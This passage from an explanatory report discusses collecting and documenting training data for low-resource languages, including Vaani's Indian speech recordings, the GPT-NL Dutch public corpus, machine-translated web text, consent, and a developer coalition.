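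A downstream user can't repeat the original run without the corpus, but can train a new model on public text. For a language like French, with hundreds of billions of tokens, training a small model from scratch is a realistic alternative to adapting someone else's. It can also be cheaper in the long run if many people use the model. The study that tested early training estimated that a specialised model with 1 billion parameters would cost more to train than fine-tuning one with 3 billion, but would save money after about 1 trillion tokens of use. That is a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, far more than most small language communities are likely to need. The smaller model matched or beat the larger one only for mathematical proofs.

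For Swahili or Amharic, it is usually better to adapt a good multilingual model, or to persuade a large developer to include more text in those languages in its next model. Someone who can only query a closed model has only the second option. Even with perfect filters and well-chosen weights, a developer that retrains can use only the text it has, which in B's case includes nothing in the northern dialect.

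## What does collecting new language data take, and what does it leave unsolved?

To include the northern dialect of language B, a collector needs text or speech from its speakers. The collector could ask the forum's owners for permission to use its posts, or pay speakers to write or talk. Either way is slower than scraping, but the collector can decide beforehand whom the data should represent and record how each item was chosen.

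### Collection as sampling

A collector who starts with a target population can set the inclusion probabilities instead of guessing them afterwards. Suppose 30% of B's speakers are northern and 70% are southern. A team randomly recruits 500 from each group, because a proportional sample of 1,000 would have only about 300 northern speakers and contain too little of their dialect. To restore the true proportions, the team weights each northern speaker by 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6 and each southern speaker by 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4.

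If the recruits use the northern verb ending from the earlier example at the same rates as the documents (80% in the north and 10% elsewhere), the ending's estimated overall rate is 45% without weighting and 31%, the correct figure, with it.

The team still has to choose what language data to collect. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, wants collectors to prioritize data that would make useful services viable for large groups of people. That would leave most small languages until last. The center also points out that many people mix languages. A Rwandan mother may be most comfortable in Kinyarwanda but use French words when she talks about health, so a corpus of pure Kinyarwanda would represent her speech badly.

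Two speech projects in India set different targets for how much data to collect from each area. Vaani, run by the Indian Institute of Science and partners including Google, aims for about the same amount of speech from most districts it covers. *Voice of India* (2026) describes a project that grouped districts with similar dialects and matched each group's share of the data to its share of the population in the 2011 census. Equal amounts capture more regional variety, while proportional amounts better represent the average speaker. If Vaani records 800 people in each of two districts, one with 4 million residents and the other with 400,000, someone who wants every resident to count equally can give the larger district's speakers ten times the weight.

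### How Vaani records speech

By March 2026, Vaani had released 31,255 hours of speech in 105 languages from 158,441 people in 165 districts. In *VAANI*, Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain that they chose districts across the country to cover as many census languages as possible. Each district needed at least 800 speakers, who could contribute up to 15 minutes each, so 800 speakers could provide up to 200 hours. The rules required a balance of men and women, an even spread of ages from 20 to 70, and identity documents showing that each speaker was from the area.

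Local coordinators travelled around each district to sign people up. A phone app then showed them photographs, some taken in the same district, and prompted them to say whatever came to mind in the language they use at home. This works for people who can't read and for languages without a script.

Programs checked the recordings for problems such as long silences and missing consent forms. People from the same district then listened to the flagged recordings and a random tenth of the others, and judged, among other things, whether the speaker sounded local. If fewer than 3% of the recordings in a batch broke the rules, the project accepted and paid for the whole batch. If more than 10% did, it rejected the batch. If the share was in between, the contractor had to replace the bad recordings with new ones from similar speakers. Pulikodan and colleagues call the process resource-intensive but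 don't say what it cost.

The team published the data under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. Each recording comes with the speaker's district, gender, languages and history of residence. They also recorded age, education and social class, but these aren't in the paper's list of published fields. Without them, an outsider couldn't correct for having too many graduates among the speakers, for example.

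Vaani's sample is also biased. It excluded people under 20 or over 70, and coordinators filled quotas instead of drawing names at random, so people who were easy to reach were probably more likely to be included. The speech consists of short descriptions of photographs, so it is unlikely to cover the rules for inheriting grazing land. Pulikodan and colleagues also acknowledge that most of the data is in a few majority languages. Voice of India recruited its 36,000 speakers through an online community, which probably left out people who are rarely online. But these recruitment rules are public, so other researchers can look for the people they exclude.

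Some evidence supports sampling by place. When the Vaani team trained separate speech-recognition models on Hindi from nine states, the models generally worked better in nearby states than in distant ones. A dataset labelled only "Hindi" could miss most of that variation.

### How much text speech provides

Google is funding Vaani's plan to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district in India, according to *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026). The March release covers about a fifth of the planned hours and about a fifth of the districts.

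Even the full collection would be small compared with a web corpus. If people speak 130 words a minute, 150,000 hours contain about 1.2 billion words, spread over more than 100 languages. *FineWeb2* has about 11 billion words in Hindi alone. Vaani transcribes only 5 to 10% of its audio, and the 2,043 hours transcribed so far would come to about 16 million words.

Reaching the 5 million words that Zamir and colleagues suggest for continued pretraining would take about 640 hours of transcribed speech at the same speaking rate. The Vaani team's speech-recognition experiments used 32 hours of Chakma and 24 hours of Bhojpuri. This noticeably improved those speech-recognition models, but it is far too little to teach a text model either language. Models that learn directly from audio can also use the untranscribed recordings.

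Some collected speech is meant only for testing. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026) consists of 10.9 hours of Hindi from 1,062 speakers in 102 districts. A test set like this can show that a model fails in a particular region, but it is much too small to fix the failure.

### A Dutch corpus built from public records

Collecting text on a pretraining scale is possible for a language with large archives. Common Corpus, an open collection by Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, has about two trillion tokens, but only around 8 billion are Dutch, and most of the Dutch text is about 140 years old. GPT-NL, a project funded by the Dutch government, has published a corpus with 36 billion Dutch tokens. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) lists every source.

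| Source | Dutch tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal council documents | 14.1 billion | 39% |
| Other government, parliamentary and court documents | 9.0 billion | 25% |
| YouTube transcripts translated by machine | 6.2 billion | 17% |
| Public-domain library and archive texts | 4.1 billion | 11% |
| Sentences generated from a database of facts | 1.3 billion | 4% |
| Web pages with verified licences | 0.04 billion | 0.1% |
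| Other | 1.7 billion | 5% |

The team accepted only text in the public domain or licensed for commercial use with no condition beyond giving credit. This rule excluded Wikipedia, whose licence requires adapted versions to carry the same terms. It also excluded nearly all web text. In seven crawls, the team found 2.8 billion Dutch tokens on pages that seemed to have a Creative Commons licence. After they excluded unsuitable licences and checked the largest sites by hand, about 1.5% of those tokens remained.

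They also inspected a sample of each collection and adjusted its filters, because a standard filter might score a dialect as less Dutch and remove it. Each collection then got a risk rating, and the model will generally train on the riskier ones fewer times.

The corpus is documented, but it still isn't representative of Dutch. Almost two thirds of it is official paperwork, and the conversational Dutch in the YouTube transcripts is translated from English and Spanish speech. Van Oort and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus has little recent information about the world. To compensate, the GPT-NL model also trains on about 25 billion Dutch tokens licensed from news publishers and other partners. The project will publish only descriptions of that text, so outsiders can't check it.

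This approach would work for few low-resource languages. The council documents alone contain about 40 times as many tokens as the earlier estimate for all the Amharic text in FineWeb2. Where councils keep their minutes in English or French, there are no such records in the languages people speak at home.

### Sending the crawler to new pages

Helping a crawler find existing pages is cheaper than collecting new data. Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) describes a campaign in which a University of Pretoria lab asked 85 people in 19 countries for the addresses of sites in African languages. They supplied 700. Common Crawl's next crawl gained 343,000 African-language pages, or about 490 per address. The number of Setswana pages rose by 279% and Luganda pages by 160%. Crawls also change for other reasons, so the campaign may not explain all of the growth.

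The lab found that much text was already in web archives under the wrong language label. It filtered a shortlist of 892,000 pages down to 109,062, keeping a page only if two classifiers agreed on its language. This should prevent many false matches, but it probably also discards real pages in languages the classifiers handle badly.

The lab's text and other open collections together contain 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of the tokens, while 173 languages have under a million each. The Swahili text has about 3.5 billion tokens, four times the estimate for FineWeb2. Some of that is probably repetition, because several of the collections draw on Common Crawl and the lab removed only exact duplicates.

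### How much web text is already translated

Scraped text in a small language may be machine-translated rather than written by its speakers. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, matched 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages with their translations on other web pages. Of these sentences, 57% belonged to sets of translations covering three or more languages. The average set size was 4.0 for sentences in the ten languages with the most text and 8.6 for those in the ten with the least. Translations in larger sets were worse, which suggests that machines had produced them.

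The 57% is a share of translated sentences, not of the web. In the researchers' full set of sentences, 9.4% of the English ones and 17.5% of the French ones had a match in another language. They couldn't calculate this share for the 36 smallest languages. They inferred that machines wrote a large fraction of the web in less-resourced languages, but didn't measure this directly. The conclusion doesn't apply to languages that translation programs don't cover. The pages date from 2017 to 2020, before chatbots made it easy to produce text in bulk, so the machine-written share could be higher now.

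Sites also choose what to translate. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of English sentences translated into only one other language, and 40.1% of those available in eight or more languages. The researchers looked up a sample of these, and most came from low-quality articles on subjects such as tips for new boat owners, probably written to earn advertising money. Translation can therefore increase a small language's share of the web without its speakers writing anything.

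### Translation and synthetic text as substitutes

Developers can also translate good English text on purpose. Velasco and Roque (2025) tested this in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* by training small models on Indonesian and Tamil. The table shows how often their largest model, with 774 million parameters, ranked a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50%.

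| Training text | Indonesian | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| Native text only (4.3 billion tokens in Indonesian, 5.0 billion in Tamil) | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Translated text only (2.9 billion, 4.8 billion) | 49.7% | 62.8% |
| The same translated text, then native text (1.0 billion, 2.5 billion) | 54.5% | 72.8% |

Translated text alone taught the models much less grammar. But the Tamil model that trained on translations first did slightly better than the native-only model, despite using half as much native text. In both languages, models trained on translations and then native text also predicted native text better than models trained on the same amount of native text alone. The Tamil result is surprising because the translation program was very poor at Tamil, scoring 4.6 on BLEU, compared with 38.7 for Indonesian. Recognising toxic comments, which depends more on culture, required more native text.

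Translation can also make a model's language less natural. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) found that models trained on English text translated from 24 languages were worse at predicting native English and at judging which sentences were acceptable, and that the results depended on the original language. The researchers consider this a best case, because machines translate into English better than into smaller languages. Translation therefore seems most useful as a supplement, as it was when Zamir and colleagues added translated text to Chichewa web pages.

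Developers can also have a language model write new text. Van Oort and colleagues excluded text that a model had written from its own knowledge, because nobody can trace where its facts came from. They did allow a program to turn database entries, such as Willem-Alexander's title of Prince of Orange, into Dutch sentences, which a language model then reworded to make them less repetitive. The results still fell short of human writing. A model that wasn't trained on any text in B's northern dialect can't write examples of it.

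### Consent and the right to refuse

People whose text ends up in a scraped corpus usually haven't agreed to it. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the Mozilla Data Collective, calls reliance on scraped language data AI's "original sin", according to Pollard. The collective, a platform where communities can share datasets on their own terms, opened in November 2025 with over 30,000 hours of speech in 300 languages (Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025)), an average of about 100 hours per language.

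By May 2026 the platform had more than 600 datasets from over 190 organisations, including oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon, and Romansh newspapers from Switzerland. The Mozilla Foundation (2026) has committed up to $10 million to it. Owners can already approve each download, and a planned payment system will let them charge for access. Some contributors prefer fully open licences, while others want more control or payment (SiliconANGLE (2026)).

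The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which campaigns for a more multilingual internet, has published a planning framework called the Minimum Viable Dataset. According to CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*, it helps communities assess how well AI represents their language and work out what data each kind of tool would need and how to keep control of that data. In an April draft, the working group combined an index of a language's readiness for AI with a list of the data needed for each capability (Vergnolle, 2026, *Finalizing the MVD Framework*). The framework doesn't supply data, and CODI has yet to turn it into a practical toolkit.

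Some communities may not want anyone to collect their language. *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Data* (Harris, 2026) introduces advice from Creative Commons and Local Contexts for museums, libraries and archives. According to the advice, there can be legitimate reasons not to digitise material or share it openly, even when copyright has expired. The advice is that institutions should seek free, prior and informed consent, meaning the community agrees without pressure, before the work starts, and knowing how others will use the material. An archive of old recordings could therefore pass GPT-NL's copyright test and still be unsuitable for training.

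Vaani checks for a consent form from each speaker, but a speaker might record a story that others in the community consider private. The community may also disagree about who can decide for it. If its leaders refuse, speakers who want a good chatbot in their language lose out, but letting any speaker upload the stories takes control away from those who object. A release under an open licence is hard to reverse, because copies and trained models will remain even if the community changes its mind.

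A refusal gives some text an inclusion probability of zero, as the forum's block did. A developer who respects the refusal has to leave the gap and disclose it.

### Getting developers to use the data

A new dataset has no effect on AI models until someone trains one on it. In September 2026, 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation, joined a coalition convened by the Gates Foundation. Their goal is that within five years, 3.4 billion people who speak underrepresented languages will be able to use AI in their own language (Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026)).

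The Gates Foundation's joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls for open data collected with consent, for benchmarks, and for making sure that "model-makers use them". But it sets no budget or target for how much data to collect. The members will spend the coming year working out the coalition's structure, and a secretariat will track what each has promised. Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't among the signatories, though they could still use any data the coalition makes open.

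The companies that did sign have some reason to follow through. Elizabeth Kelly of Anthropic told Pollard that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular." CODI, which also joined, wants the developers to test their systems on low-resource languages.

Developers also have to give a new dataset enough weight in training. A collection of 100 million tokens, used once, would make up only 0.0006% of a 17-trillion-token training run. The developer would have to repeat it or save it for a later stage of training for it to have much effect.

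Collectors may find it hard to tell whether a company has used their dataset, since training summaries list few languages and sources. They could prepare for this by hiding random numbers in the text before releasing it, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for websites.
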